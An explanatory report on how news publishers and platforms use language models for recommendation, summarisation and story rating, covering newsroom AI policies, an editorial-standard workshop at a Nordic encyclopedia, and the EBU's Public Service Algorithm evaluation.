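# Aligning language models with editorial values in news personalization and summarization

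## What are editorial values, and where do language models now apply them?

Editorial values are the norms by which a news organisation selects and presents stories. They include accuracy, attribution, impartiality, viewpoint diversity and public service. Journalists apply them when a reporter checks a figure, an editor changes a headline, or editors choose the lead story at a morning meeting. Language models now do some of this work. A language model is software that learns from large amounts of text how to continue a passage, which lets it condense an article, answer a question about it, rate its importance or reword it. Publishers use these models on their own journalism, and technology companies use them on news from many publishers, most visibly in AI assistants, which are general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini that answer questions by searching the web. Aligning a model with editorial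 values means getting its output to respect the norms a careful journalist would follow in the same job.

Suppose a local paper is covering a town council's vote to close a public library. Accuracy means that what the paper prints is true, so an editor holds the story until the reporter has checked the closing date against the council's minutes. Attribution means telling readers where a claim comes from, so the article presents the expected saving as the finance officer's estimate, not as a fact. Impartiality means taking no side where the public divides, so the headline reads "Council votes to close library" rather than "Council abandons readers". Viewpoint diversity means carrying the range of positions people hold, so over the week the paper runs pieces by a librarian, a councillor who voted for closure and a parent who never uses the library. Public service means covering what people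 need to know as citizens, even if few would look for it, so the vote leads the home page although a football transfer would draw more readers. For public service media, such as the BBC or Germany's ZDF, serving the whole public is a legal or chartered duty. At other outlets, it depends on professional conviction and on what the owner will pay for.

These norms can conflict. If a reporter spends ten minutes checking the meeting record, a rival may publish first. Impartiality can damage accuracy if a paper gives a false claim the same standing as a true one. A two-line summary may have room for the saving or the name of the person who estimated it, but not both. Personalisation raises a harder conflict between relevance to one reader and a common public agenda. The library matters more to a parent of small children than to a commuter, but if each sees only what suits them, residents stop debating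 the same issues. Editors settle such conflicts case by case, often without stating a rule, but anyone who hands the job to software has to supply a rule or a substitute for one.

### How a news recommender works

A news recommender is software that chooses and orders stories for a reader. It first collects candidates, typically everything the publisher has put out in the last day or two, minus what the reader has already opened, and then scores them. *A Survey on LLM-based News Recommender Systems* (Wang, Liesaputra and Huang, 2025) describes a common design with three components. A news encoder turns the text of each story into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that stories on similar subjects get similar numbers. A user encoder builds a vector for the reader from the stories the reader has clicked on. A click predictor compares the two vectors and returns a matching score.

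The simplest way to compare a reader's vector with a story's is to multiply them entry by entry and add the products. If the vectors have only two entries, one for football and one for local politics, a reader at (0.9, 0.2) and a transfer story at (0.8, 0.1) give 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The same reader and the library vote story, at (0.1, 0.9), give 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, none with such a clear label.

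Football stories would fill this reader's screen if the list were sorted by score alone. The third step, re-ranking, reorders the scored list to meet a further goal. A rule such as "one local public-affairs story in the top three" would lift the library vote above transfer stories with much higher scores. Normative diversity, meaning diversity judged by what a stated view of democracy requires of the news, is usually introduced at this step. The last step, display, sets each story's position, picture and headline. This is also an editorial matter, since many readers see only the headline.

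The name "click predictor" fairly describes what the score measures. Developers train these systems on logs of which stories appeared on a reader's screen and which ones the reader opened. Wang and colleagues list one public dataset, from the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet, that contains 37 million impression logs and 251 million interactions. Clicks are one of several engagement metrics, which measure reader behaviour. Others include click-through rate (the share of a story's appearances that lead to a click), reading time and return visits. Publishers get these data immediately, in bulk and almost free. No newsroom has records on that scale of whether its stories were fair, and a story's click count is little guide to whether the community needed to read it.

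Language models first entered this pipeline in the news encoder, where models such as BERT, which represent text but do not write it, replaced older neural networks. Wang and colleagues put the improvement at approximately 3%. Generative models came later, and they add descriptions of news categories, filter out low-value stories, or combine several stories into one narrative for a particular reader. The survey puts their improvement at approximately 10%, but they require considerable training time and computing resources. Studies in this field mostly measure performance by how well a system predicts clicks, so both figures describe better predictions of what a reader will open.

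### How a language model summarises or answers

To summarise an article, the publisher's software sends the model a prompt made up of an instruction, such as "Summarise the article below in three sentences for a general reader", followed by the article. A reader's question isn't tied to a single article, so the system first performs retrieval. It searches a collection of documents, which may be one paper's archive or the open web, and copies the best-matching passages into the prompt. The model then generates the answer. It computes how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is given everything before it, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

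Those probabilities depend on both the article in the prompt and what the model learned in training, and the output does not show which of the two a given phrase came from. Suppose the article on the library gives the vote, the date and the estimated saving. A model trained on a thousand stories about library closures may well write that the library "will close in March after years of falling visitor numbers". If the article never mentioned visitor numbers, the part about them is a hallucination, meaning content in a model's output that its source does not support. A summary is faithful if its source supports everything in it.

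Both terms compare a text with its source rather than with the facts. The phrase about visitor numbers would still be a hallucination even if the numbers had fallen. If the reporter got the date wrong, a summary that repeats it is faithful but inaccurate. Retrieval can produce the same result when a search returns last year's article and the model faithfully summarises a plan the council has since dropped. A faithful summary can also leave out the reasons of the councillors who voted for closure, a failure of viewpoint diversity that no check for unsupported content will catch. Editorialisation, a subtler problem, is wording added by a model that implies a judgement absent from the source. "The council pushed through the closure" describes the same event as "the council voted for the closure" but implies criticism of the council.

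### Four jobs, for publishers and for platforms

Language models now do four jobs in news. They summarise articles, for example as bullet points above the text. They answer questions about the news. They score or rank stories, either within a recommender or when someone asks for a rating directly. They also rewrite text for a particular reader, in simpler words, in another language or under a different headline. Wang and colleagues describe a proposal to have a generative model reword headlines for users of a recommender to reduce media bias.

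The jobs put different values at risk. Ranking leaves the articles unchanged but affects which ones readers see, so the main concerns are viewpoint diversity and public service. For summaries and answers, the main concerns are accuracy and attribution. Rewriting articles for individual readers puts all the values at risk, and it also makes full editorial review impossible, because no editor can read thousands of versions of the same story.

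Who runs the model matters just as much. A publisher that applies a model to its own journalism controls the source text and the prompt, can correct mistakes, and has its own name on the result. A platform draws on many publishers' articles, often within one answer, and none of those publishers sees the answer before the reader does. *Publishing trends for 2026* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that tech platforms have overtaken publishers as a source of news globally. At a United Nations side event in July 2026, Luis Jiménez of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the association of public service media, complained that AI companies place themselves between newsrooms and audiences and so hide bylines and editorial principles (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The EBU is a party to the dispute over who is responsible for platform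 summaries, but the description holds for any answer that blends several outlets into one paragraph.

One publisher, the New York Times, quietly gave a small subset of visitors a new AI-powered search page in the summer of 2026, as Tani (2026) revealed on the news site Semafor in *New York Times tests out AI-generated search summaries*. Abu-Fadel (2026) relays the details in *The New York Times tests AI-generated summaries inside its own site search*. The page responds to a query with excerpts from Times stories, links to them, and a summary of several sentences that a model writes from Times journalism alone. According to Semafor, this was the first time the paper had tested AI-generated text on readers without a journalist or editor reviewing it first. A Times spokesperson called the feature an experiment in better search. The newsroom's union was bargaining over a contract that would require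 human oversight of AI, and its unit chair, Jim Luttrell, warned that mistakes in the summaries could damage readers' trust.

The Times has restricted what its system retrieves but not what it generates. The system searches only the paper's own work, so no unreliable website can get into the answer. The model can still write a sentence that no Times article supports, or combine two articles into a claim found in neither. Tani also raised the possibility that someone could deliberately prompt the system to give a bad answer and circulate it as evidence against the paper. The Times had announced no wider rollout by late August, and Semafor's report did not cover how the paper labels the summaries or what it does when one is wrong. No one at the Times reads the summaries before readers see them, whereas The Media Copilot, the trade site that published Abu-Fadel's account, tells readers that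 an AI drafts such posts and that its editors then revise them.

### What readers do and think

The best current figures come from two surveys by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. Its annual *Digital News Report* covers almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to material published by the Norwegian foundation Fritt Ord (2026). The institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Argentina.

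Few people deliberately use AI for news, but the share is growing. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people said they use AI assistants for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% called AI their main source. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. It is 18% among the most intensive news consumers and 7% among people who look at the news once a day. The nine-country survey also shows growth. In the six countries with data since 2024, weekly use of AI for any purpose has reached 51%, and use for news has risen from 3% to 6% to 9% (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*).

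Many people see AI-written text without going to an AI assistant for it. Across the nine countries, 57% had seen or used AI-generated answers or summaries in a search engine during the previous week, and 20% had come across a bullet-point AI summary of the news. A model's editorial tendencies therefore reach many more people than the tenth who ask it about current affairs.

People who use AI assistants for news want several of the jobs described above. Of these users, 42% ask follow-up questions, 35% get the latest news, 34% ask for summaries and 30% have the news made easier to understand. A third ask whether a news source is reliable, a judgement publishers can hardly offer about themselves. Summarising is the most common use in Britain and Canada. These requests show demand for personalisation, since answering a follow-up question or simplifying a story produces a text for one person.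 The Reuters Institute researchers see highly personalised, low-effort answers as part of the appeal and doubt that individual publishers can match them. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* warns that such answers could reinforce what users already believe and splinter public debate, but says they could also make complex topics more accessible and show people a wider range of perspectives.

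People who use AI assistants are more likely to trust news from them. Only 37% of people trust most news most of the time, the lowest level since 2015 according to Advanced Television, and 20% trust news from AI assistants. That second figure is 44% among users of the assistants and 17% among non-users. Simon reports that 72% of people who use AI for news trust the answers they get, but the question and the countries differ, so the two user figures do not measure the same thing. Neither figure is evidence that the answers are good, because people who distrust the tools mostly stay away from them. Even among users, 64% named faster or easier answers as a reason for using AI, while only 21% named more reliable information.

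Whether readers go on to the original article is harder to establish. In 27 markets, 4% of respondents said that they always or often click through from an AI assistant to the news source, against 19% from search and 17% from social media. The 4% is a share of all respondents, though The Decoder reports it next to active users' trust, which makes it look like a share of those users. Only 9% of respondents use an assistant for news, so more than two in five of those users report clicking through regularly. These figures are self-reported, and the Reuters Institute researchers caution that they may be too high or too low. People who click through from AI assistants are more likely than those who click through from search or social media to do so to verify the news or learn about its source.

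Attitudes to AI in journalism have barely changed while this use has grown. *Audiences Still Want Humans Behind the News, Reuters Finds* (Coats, 2026) reports that 12% of people across the nine countries are comfortable with news made entirely by AI, the same share as in 2024. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the share rises only to 19% with some human oversight, and that discomfort is especially high for commentary and opinion. The phrase "checked by an editor" will therefore probably not reassure most readers. However, the survey question is about producing news, and readers who dislike the idea of AI reporters may not mind a three-sentence AI summary above a journalist's article.

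## How do publishers turn editorial norms into instructions a model can follow?

Publishers usually start with a staff policy that sets what employees may use AI for and who approves the result. At the Associated Press (AP), journalists may use it for early research, transcription, translation, headlines and story summaries, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). They may not use it to replace original reporting, source verification, fact-checking or editorial judgement, and a journalist must review everything it produces. AP began more cautiously in 2024, when it tried generative AI in three areas, including Spanish translation. Every item had to start from an AP journalist's work, according to America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*.

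The Guardian's earlier code barred AI-generated text from published journalism except in "exceptional and specific circumstances", and a senior duty editor had to approve each exception, according to MediaPost's *'The Guardian' Updates Its Editorial Code*. In March 2026 the paper made AI training compulsory and promised readers a footnote wherever generative AI plays a significant part. It is also building its own tools to match its editorial standards, according to *The Guardian updates its AI policies around training, trust and in-house tools*. The BBC once told staff not to use generative AI for news stories or factual research, according to *Corporation AI leads lift the lid on soon-to-be-published guidance* in the trade magazine Broadcast. Its editorial guidelines that took effect in September 2025 gave new emphasis to how programme-makers should use AI and moved impartiality ahead of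 accuracy, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*.

These rules bind people. Under Quanta Magazine's *AI Editorial Policy*, staff at the science magazine treat anything a model generates as "unvetted source material" until a human approves it. IPSO, a British press regulator, holds editors to the same code for all published content, whatever tools they used, as Steigenberger explains in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*

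If a publisher pastes such a policy into the prompt of its summarising tool, the model cannot follow the instruction that a journalist must review its output. The instruction to "be impartial" can affect the wording of a summary, but the model will rely on whatever meaning of "impartial" it picked up in training. Developers commonly train models on a few broad principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, together with ratings from human annotators. Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026) point out in *Editorial Alignment* that Bai and colleagues, who introduced a method of training models on written principles in 2022, mostly let their annotators interpret "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" as they saw fit.

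A short ethics code is enough for journalists who have spent years watching editors apply it. Noveck (2026) reports in *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* that the Society of Professional Journalists in the United States is revising its voluntary code, chiefly because of AI, and that the new draft has 967 words.

CNTI's *AI Journalism Working Group* (2026), a briefing from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, found that newsroom policies resemble one another and seldom give practical guidance, least of all on tools from outside suppliers. Yet few publishers can afford to build their own language model. A 2024 column on the site of America's Newspapers, a trade association, described an Oxford working paper that also found strikingly similar guidelines, in this case across 12 countries, and few that included any plan for enforcement.

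Encyclopedias have the same gap. Norway's Store norske leksikon and Denmark's Lex both ban AI-generated articles, but such a ban doesn't cover how a chatbot should retell the articles people write. Sweden's Nationalencyklopedin already offers schools an AI assistant, and Enni and colleagues found no published standard for how it treats contested topics. Store norske leksikon also built a chatbot but did not launch it because the models of the time hallucinated too much. A newspaper that insists on human reporters but puts an AI summary above every article also has to decide how the AI should retell their work.

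### From guidelines to system design

A vague instruction does limited harm if a journalist reads every output before publication, because the journalist can supply what the instruction leaves out. But thorough review is now hard to sustain. For the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* (August 2026), Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries. Almost every newsroom still regarded human oversight as its main protection. Yet Annika Ruoranen, who used to lead responsible AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, said middle managers had no time left in their day for AI governance. At the Indian news site Scroll, close checking tired staff so much that managers limited how much AI-assisted material anyone has to review. Veronika Macurova Krizova of Czech Television doubted how much a review is worth when reviewers can so easily skip opening the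 citations.

Some newsrooms have no AI policy, usually for lack of time or money, and their journalists use tools such as ChatGPT without one. Others rely on written principles, a committee and human review. A few large organisations, including the BBC, YLE and Czech Television, have appointed specialist staff. The BBC's editorial policy unit is responsible for the principles. A separate team under James Fletcher, which includes people who evaluate systems, works to ensure that AI does not undermine them.

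Several interviewees have built editorial decisions into the design of their systems. The Danish group JP/Politikens uses a "Values Compass", a framework in which a publisher defines its role in society before it chooses any technology. Factchequeado, a fact-checking organisation for Spanish speakers in the United States, runs a chatbot, Chat Migrante, that draws only on selected official sources and the organisation's own journalism. Factchequeado wrote regular automated testing into its agreement with the supplier and also evaluates the chatbot itself every fortnight. Sannuta Raghu at Scroll has developed the "News Atom", which labels each sentence of a story with its origin, attribution and editorial context, so that software reusing the sentence can keep track of who said it. The Reuters Institute article gives no error rates for these systems, so it is better evidence of what newsrooms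 are building than of how well those systems work.

### What editors know but have not written down

Editors find it surprisingly hard to write the rules because much of what they know is tacit, meaning that they apply it reliably but cannot fully put it into words. An experienced editor can see at once that a paragraph is wrong for the publication without being able to state beforehand the principle it breaks. Enni and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should give editors something to edit, because editors who describe their standards in the abstract tend to repeat official policy or rationalise their own habits.

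In *AI should embody our values*, Komatsu, Gutierrez Lopez and colleagues (2020) had already argued that designers should look for values in newsroom practice. They interviewed 11 journalists in Britain, each about one of their own stories. They laid out 16 cards, each naming a value from the codes of Reuters and AP or from a well-known book on journalism, and asked which four or five had mattered in that story. Nine journalists chose truth, eight originality and seven public interest, but only three chose impartiality. The journalists then discussed how four imagined AI tools, such as one that detects newsworthy topics on social media, might support or undermine those values.

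The journalists used the same words for different practices. One understood impartiality as not conveying too much of one side. Another thought that some subjects, such as climate change, probably did not call for impartiality, although a previous newsroom had considered it essential. The same journalist's colleagues disagreed about whether the royal family's activities are a matter of public interest. Komatsu and colleagues concluded that a single set of values for all of journalism would hide such differences. They preferred to design for one organisation's values and to identify those values through research, because a published code may suit the organisation but still conflict with the values of the people in it. A tool designed this way may be of little use to anyone else.

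In the card exercise, only one of the 11 journalists picked the attribution card. The others probably passed over it because saying where a claim comes from is so ingrained that it no longer feels like a choice, not because they thought it unimportant. This supports the argument about tacit knowledge. However, the study is small and predates ChatGPT. Its imagined tools were for reporters at work, so it offers no direct evidence about text that goes straight to readers.

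Later work also found that values vary between and within newsrooms. *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) reports that Reuters, the BBC and the Guardian use AI in ways that reflect their funding and editorial values. For *Safeguarding the Journalistic DNA*, Bastian, Helberger and Makhortykh (2021) interviewed journalists, data scientists and product managers at a Dutch and a Swiss newspaper that were designing or redesigning news recommenders. Interviewees weighted particular values differently, which makes it hard to translate values consistently into a design. So studying a single newsroom doesn't settle whose version of a norm the software should follow, and its editors have to work that out among themselves.

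### Editing first, rules afterwards

Enni and colleagues organised such a discussion at a Nordic online encyclopedia that was developing a question-answering chatbot. The project team had already decided that the chatbot would rely on the encyclopedia's own articles, decline questions outside that domain, and prioritize the most relevant material over complete coverage. They had not yet decided how the answers should read.

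In late 2025 four senior editors, all of whom help train new colleagues, met a project manager and a researcher to criticise a prototype and imagine a better one. They worried most about the source material, because the encyclopedia's articles vary in quality and some are outdated or contradict each other. They also thought the prototype too formal for its main users, who are young or have no academic background. The meeting produced reasonable aims, such as weighting sources by quality and recency. But although the editors knew what tone they wanted, they didn't know how to express it in a form that developers could build into the system.

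The researchers therefore designed a second workshop around editing, in spring 2026. Four senior editors took part, three of them from the first meeting. Beforehand, they received 20 question-and-answer pairs from real users' sessions with the prototype, and each chose three to edit as they would any other text. At the workshop they presented their changes, and the group turned the reasons into a list of values, good practices and limits. Entries could contradict each other at first, but the group then resolved the contradictions or, where it couldn't, decided which entry should take priority and when. The editors then received a set of invented answers, which they could change only if an entry on the list justified it. If they wanted a change that no entry supported, they had to amend the list. Finally, they ranked the entries by their value and the effort needed to implement them.

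The editors' comments on the real answers were mostly about content and structure. When a user asked about train departures, the prototype described the geography and history of the stations before mentioning that an encyclopedia was the wrong place to ask. The editors wanted the conclusion first. An answer about a form of neurodivergence contained nothing false, but it could reinforce a prejudice because it left out context that readers needed. The editors generally wanted shorter and simpler answers, but in this case they wanted a longer and more complex one.

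The invented answers drew out the editors' views on style. The researchers had used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write them in four exaggerated voices, including a popular-science storyteller and a social-media personality fond of emojis. The editors did not object to the information. They rejected anything condescending, chatty or figurative, and anything that addressed the reader directly, which one of them described as trying to "crawl into the reader's head". They had not managed to state these limits in the first workshop or earlier in the second, although style had come up both times. This is the study's best evidence that editors' knowledge is tacit, but it comes from only four people, and the researchers chose the voices, so other voices might have produced other rules.

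The result was an editorial standard, a written document that states editorial values as rules a model's output can be held to. It has five values: respect for the reader's time and attention, appropriate context, pedagogical presentation, no talking down, and a neutral, measured tone. Twelve rules put them into practice:

- On structure, an answer opens with a paragraph that summarises the main points, shows how the system has interpreted the question, and keeps the detail for later.
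- On explanation, it defines essential concepts, avoids needless jargon and complexity, places historical facts in time and place, and takes its examples only from the source material.
- On tone, it avoids emotional or normative judgements, direct address, assumptions about the reader, and figurative or narrative language.
- On matters such as abbreviations, it follows the encyclopedia's existing style guide.

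The developers then replaced the conversational format with an impersonal one that had a lead paragraph, an optional note on how the system had interpreted the question, and a more detailed body. They did this mainly by controlling what goes into the prompt (context engineering) and using software to restrict what the model can write next (constrained generation).

Enni and colleagues did not measure the effect on outputs. They report no scores from before and after the change and no comparison by readers or other editors. The study shows that editors can produce a standard that developers can use, but it does not show how often the chatbot follows that standard or whether readers are better off.

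The twelve rules were also written for an encyclopedia, whose editors can revise an article at leisure. A news story may change within the hour and often consists largely of people disagreeing, but none of the rules covers attribution, the balance between opposing views, or telling readers when information was current. A ban on narrative language would also rule out much feature writing. The method probably transfers better than the rules, and Enni and colleagues believe it would work for news organisations, but they have tried it only at the encyclopedia.

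### What each technique can express

Giving a language model a rule makes it more likely to comply but, unlike with ordinary software, doesn't guarantee it, so developers usually combine several techniques. Rules and examples of good and bad output in the prompt change the probabilities of the words that come after them. Restricting the sources limits what retrieval can find, and an output template fixes the parts of an answer and their order. Fine-tuning alters the model itself through further training, for instance on thousands of drafts paired with an editor's corrected versions. A filter checks the finished text and can block it.

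| Technique | What it can express | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rule | Any norm an editor can put into a sentence, with its exceptions | A guarantee that the model will comply |
| Examples | Tone, degree and borderline cases that are hard to define | Which feature of the example matters; the model may copy its length or phrasing instead |
| Restricted sources | Which publications count as reliable, and how recent they must be | How to word an answer, or what to include from a long article |
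| Output template | Order, length and compulsory parts | Whether the contents of each part are true or fair |
| Fine-tuning | House style and other habits that nobody has written down | The reason for a change, or an exception that an editor needs this afternoon |
| Filter | Firm limits, such as no quotation that is missing from the article | How to write a better version |

Templates look the most dependable, but they can't guarantee that a summary is accurate. Suppose a summary of the library vote must have a field for the speaker, and the software accepts only people whom the article names. The model gives "critics" a probability of 0.6, "the finance officer" 0.3 and "the librarian" 0.1. The software removes "critics" and rescales the other two to 0.75 and 0.25 so that they add up to 1. This ensures that the field contains someone the article names, but that person may not be the speaker.

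Fine-tuning is the only technique here that can learn a standard no one has managed to state, which makes it attractive if editors' knowledge is tacit. But it gives editors less control over the standard, because they can't look inside a fine-tuned model to read and debate its rule on attribution, as they could with a prompt. Enni and colleagues warn that training on people's preferences tends to reduce those people to sources of data. A publisher can also train for several goals at once, such as editorial quality and clicks, and how much weight to give each is an editorial decision.

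### One norm, worked through

Take the norm "attribute an opinion to whoever holds it". Any reporter understands it, but as an instruction to a model it has gaps. It isn't clear whether an estimate counts as an opinion, or who holds an estimate that the council leader quotes from the finance officer. A publisher might write this into the prompt:

> When you report an opinion, estimate or prediction, name its original holder in the same sentence. Do not add an attribution to anything the article presents as fact. If the article does not make the holder clear, write "holder unclear" in the review field.

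The second sentence prevents a mistake that a model could make by following only the first. For example, the model might write "The council claims it voted to close the library," which makes a matter of record sound doubtful by attributing it.

The publisher then adds sample summaries. Suppose the article reports a vote of seven to five, the finance officer's estimate that closure will save £180,000 a year, and a remark by a Councillor Dale that the branch "has had its day". A good summary reads: "The council voted seven to five to close the library. The finance officer estimates a saving of £180,000 a year, and Councillor Dale said the branch 'has had its day'." A bad one reads: "The council will save £180,000 a year by closing a library that has had its day." Everything in the bad version has some basis in the article, so a check for invented content might pass it, but it presents an estimate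 as fact and one councillor's view as the paper's own. A near miss is also a useful sample. "Critics say the library has had its day" attributes the opinion, but to a group that the article never mentions.

For the test, editors could choose 200 articles from the archive, including hard cases such as anonymous sources, opinion columns and one person quoting another. Two editors would separately mark each opinion in the model's summaries as correctly attributed, wrongly attributed or unattributed. If they often disagree, the rule needs rewriting before anyone judges the model by it. They should also count how many of each article's opinions appear in the summary, because a model that left out every opinion would make no attribution errors.

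The pass mark depends on how serious each type of error is. One journalist interviewed by Komatsu and colleagues said that 90% accuracy was "not good enough" for journalism. If the 200 summaries contain 300 opinions, the editors might tolerate nine (3%) without attribution but none attributed to the wrong person, because misattributing an opinion is worse than leaving a name out.

Even if the model gets no names wrong in 300 independent cases, the test only rules out error rates much above 1%. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A newspaper that publishes 40 summaries a day, containing 60 opinions in total, could therefore pass the test and still misattribute about four opinions a week. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence, the editors would have to mark about 3,000 opinions.

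Under the escalation path, when "holder unclear" appears in the review field, the software publishes the article without the summary and alerts the duty editor. If a wrong name gets through, the editor removes the summary, publishes a correction and adds the article to the test set. The team repeats the test whenever someone changes the prompt or the supplier updates the model. The team also checks live output for errors that the test set missed, and a second model can do some of this checking.

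Labels in the style of the News Atom would make this easier. If the article's data recorded that the £180,000 was the finance officer's estimate, the model would not have to infer whose figure it was.

### Do explicit rules flatten judgement?

An editor might object that this procedure replaces judgement with a checklist. In the answer about neurodivergence, for example, the editors knew that the subject needed more room, but none of the twelve rules identifies the next subject that will need it. A journalist in the study by Komatsu and colleagues also said that what counts as being in the public interest changes with time. Enni and colleagues accept much of this, and describe their standard as an approximation and a starting point that editors should keep revising.

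The objection is strongest where an editor would otherwise read each text. When a system writes answers on demand, no editor reads each one, and without the publisher's rules the model follows its developer's defaults. Commercial chatbots normally address the reader as "you", which the encyclopedia's editors strongly disliked. Unwritten judgement also has a weakness. Another journalist in the 2020 study worried that colleagues who check each other's stories for balance may share the same leanings and never notice. If a rule is written down, a colleague who disagrees with it can at least challenge it.

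Some norms are harder than others to write down as rules without losing some of their meaning. Attribution loses little, because the article usually shows who said what and editors will mostly agree on whether a summary got it right. It is harder to write rules for how much a story matters to the public, although projects such as the Public Service Algorithm try to do so by having a language model score stories.

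It also matters who can change the rules. The encyclopedia's management cared at least as much about accessibility as about trustworthiness, and was more willing than the editors to relax the formal style. It also owned the project, so it could override the standard or quietly drop it without asking them. Enni and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the editors influence but no power. They propose making editors formal co-owners of the system, having them meet regularly to review its answers, and requiring a formal editorial process to override the standard.

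## Can a language model rate stories for public-service value as editors do?

Swedish Radio, Sweden's public broadcaster, already ranks news by public-service value, but people do the rating. Editors score every story before publication, and an algorithm turns the scores into a running order for the broadcaster's websites and app. The head of digital news development at the time, Zachrison (2020), in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society*, described how it works. Each story is a clip, usually one or two minutes of audio, and the editor answers three questions about it:

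- How big is the story? The choices run from "extraordinary", for the one that dominates the day, through "large" and "standard" to "light".
- How far does it meet public-service values? The editor considers whether it covers a neglected area or community, carries the voices of people affected, comes from a reporter on location, conveys strong emotions, tells its story well in sound, or grew out of dialogue with listeners.
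- How long will it stay relevant? Traffic news gets a short life span and an investigation a long one.

The software converts the answers into points and starts subtracting points as soon as the story is published. A significant story might start with 25 points and lead the page, but a couple of hours later a new story of average value will rank above it. The ranking does not use audience data. *Spellistejournalistik*, a dissertation based on fieldwork at the broadcaster, contrasts the system with those of commercial publishers, which mostly automate their news flow with data on audience behaviour.

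Editors at Swedish Radio used to sort about 40 news playlists and websites by hand. In September 2020 its 26 local newsrooms began to leave the sorting to the algorithm. Local editors continued to rate the items, partly to prevent a metropolitan bias. They rated most items "standard", which leaves the algorithm little to sort by except freshness. By 2024, 33 newsrooms were using the ratings, according to The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* (2024).

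*From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), an ethnography in the journal *Journalism*, followed the system from 2018 to 2023. Its main finding is that the ratings changed the journalism more than the sorting did. Reporters spent less time at their desks and experimented more with sound, because the rating scheme rewarded items that conveyed a place and the reporter's presence in it. Zachrison had also noticed reporters leaving the office more often, and was proud of it. But the ratings also gave managers a steady supply of data for auditing the newsroom and intervening in its work. An earlier study, *Managing Public Service* (2022), found that nobody had planned this at the start.

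Journalists can therefore start writing to raise a score that was meant for ordering stories. A report on the library vote that is recorded among the bookshelves and includes an upset parent meets several of Swedish Radio's values, more than a careful reading of the council's accounts does, although the reading of the accounts may serve the public better. When editors score the stories, they can at least argue about such cases. Zachrison describes newsrooms asking why an investigation that took months was rated only "standard".

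### The Public Service Algorithm

Swedish Radio's method needs an editor to rate every story, which is hard to arrange when stories come from many broadcasters in many languages. A European Perspective, a news exchange between European public service media, receives about 2,000 stories a day. Only 2.3% had the chance to find a new audience, according to a 2024 presentation by Jiménez and López Garrido of the EBU in *Innovation in Digital News*. The EBU's response, the Public Service Algorithm, uses a language model to rate stories instead of an editor. It grew out of a partnership between Swedish Radio and France Télévisions.

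Mel and Noir (2025), in *Public Service Algorithm*, tested the idea for the EBU. They drew 30 articles at random from the exchange, had them translated into English, and asked 30 experienced editors to score each one on four criteria. Eight language models scored the same articles. A steering committee of mainly senior editors wrote the criteria, and the scoring guide breaks each one into five points.

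| Criterion | What it looks for | One point each for |
|---|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | Expert, factual analysis of important issues | Verifiable facts; essential details; an expert voice; two or more named sources; broader insights |
| Diversity | Under-reported communities, with new voices and perspectives | Focus on an ethnic or linguistic minority; on a disadvantaged age group or disability; on a gender or sexual minority; personal testimony; an account of the group's vulnerability or of the effect on it |
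| Cross-border relevance | Something that matters to readers across Europe | A listed value, such as human rights; detailed explanation of a social or political challenge; a local or national response to a global issue; impact on people across Europe; original reporting |
| Forward-looking | Innovative and constructive approaches to widespread problems | How those involved will act; a constructive approach; an innovative response to a major challenge; a way to improve everyday life; enough background |

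The models received more explicit guides than the editors, who had only brief definitions. For instance, an expert counts only if the article gives the person's name along with a title, field or institution, and a byline that names only a news agency doesn't count as original reporting. Mel and Noir intended these guides to extend the editors' definitions without reinterpreting them. They didn't entirely succeed, because the models' guide to forward-looking stories excludes any "considered negative or repetitive", a rule missing from the editors' guide.

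Each model rated one criterion at a time and wrote its reasons before giving a score. Reasons written first can influence the score rather than only justify it afterwards. Editors can also read them to see where a score went wrong.

### How far the editors agreed

Mel and Noir first measured how far the editors agreed with each other, using the intraclass correlation coefficient in the version called ICC(2,k). It estimates how far the average score of k raters reflects real differences between articles. The standard formula is:

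ICC(2,k) = (A − E) / (A + (R − E)/n)

Here n is the number of articles. A measures how much the articles' average scores differ, R how much the raters' average scores differ, and E the variation left over once both are accounted for. If editors' scores separate the articles clearly, A is much larger than E and the result is close to 1. If the scores are mostly noise, A is hardly larger than E and the result is close to 0. (Mel and Noir print the formula with an extra term, but they calculated their results with a standard statistics package.)

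The editors scored 0.942 on in-depth analysis, 0.891 on cross-border relevance, 0.791 on diversity and 0.747 on forward-looking. By the usual convention, scores above 0.9 are excellent, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and 0.5 to 0.75 moderate.

These figures measure the reliability of the panel's average score, which can be high even when individual editors' scores are unreliable. The reliability of one editor's score is ICC(2,k) divided by k − (k − 1) × ICC(2,k), where k is the number of editors. If ten editors contributed to each figure, a single editor's reliability would be 0.62 on in-depth analysis and 0.45 on cross-border relevance, but only 0.27 on diversity and 0.23 on forward-looking. If more than ten editors produced the same panel figures, a single editor's reliability would be lower.

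One strict editor's diversity scores averaged 0.18, while a lenient colleague's averaged 3.2. Because not every editor rated every article, an article could rise in the ranking just because lenient editors happened to rate it. Only 27 of the 30 editors took part, and several rated just a handful of articles. Mel and Noir excluded editors who had completed too few ratings when they calculated the ICC, so the agreement figures cover only those who rated more.

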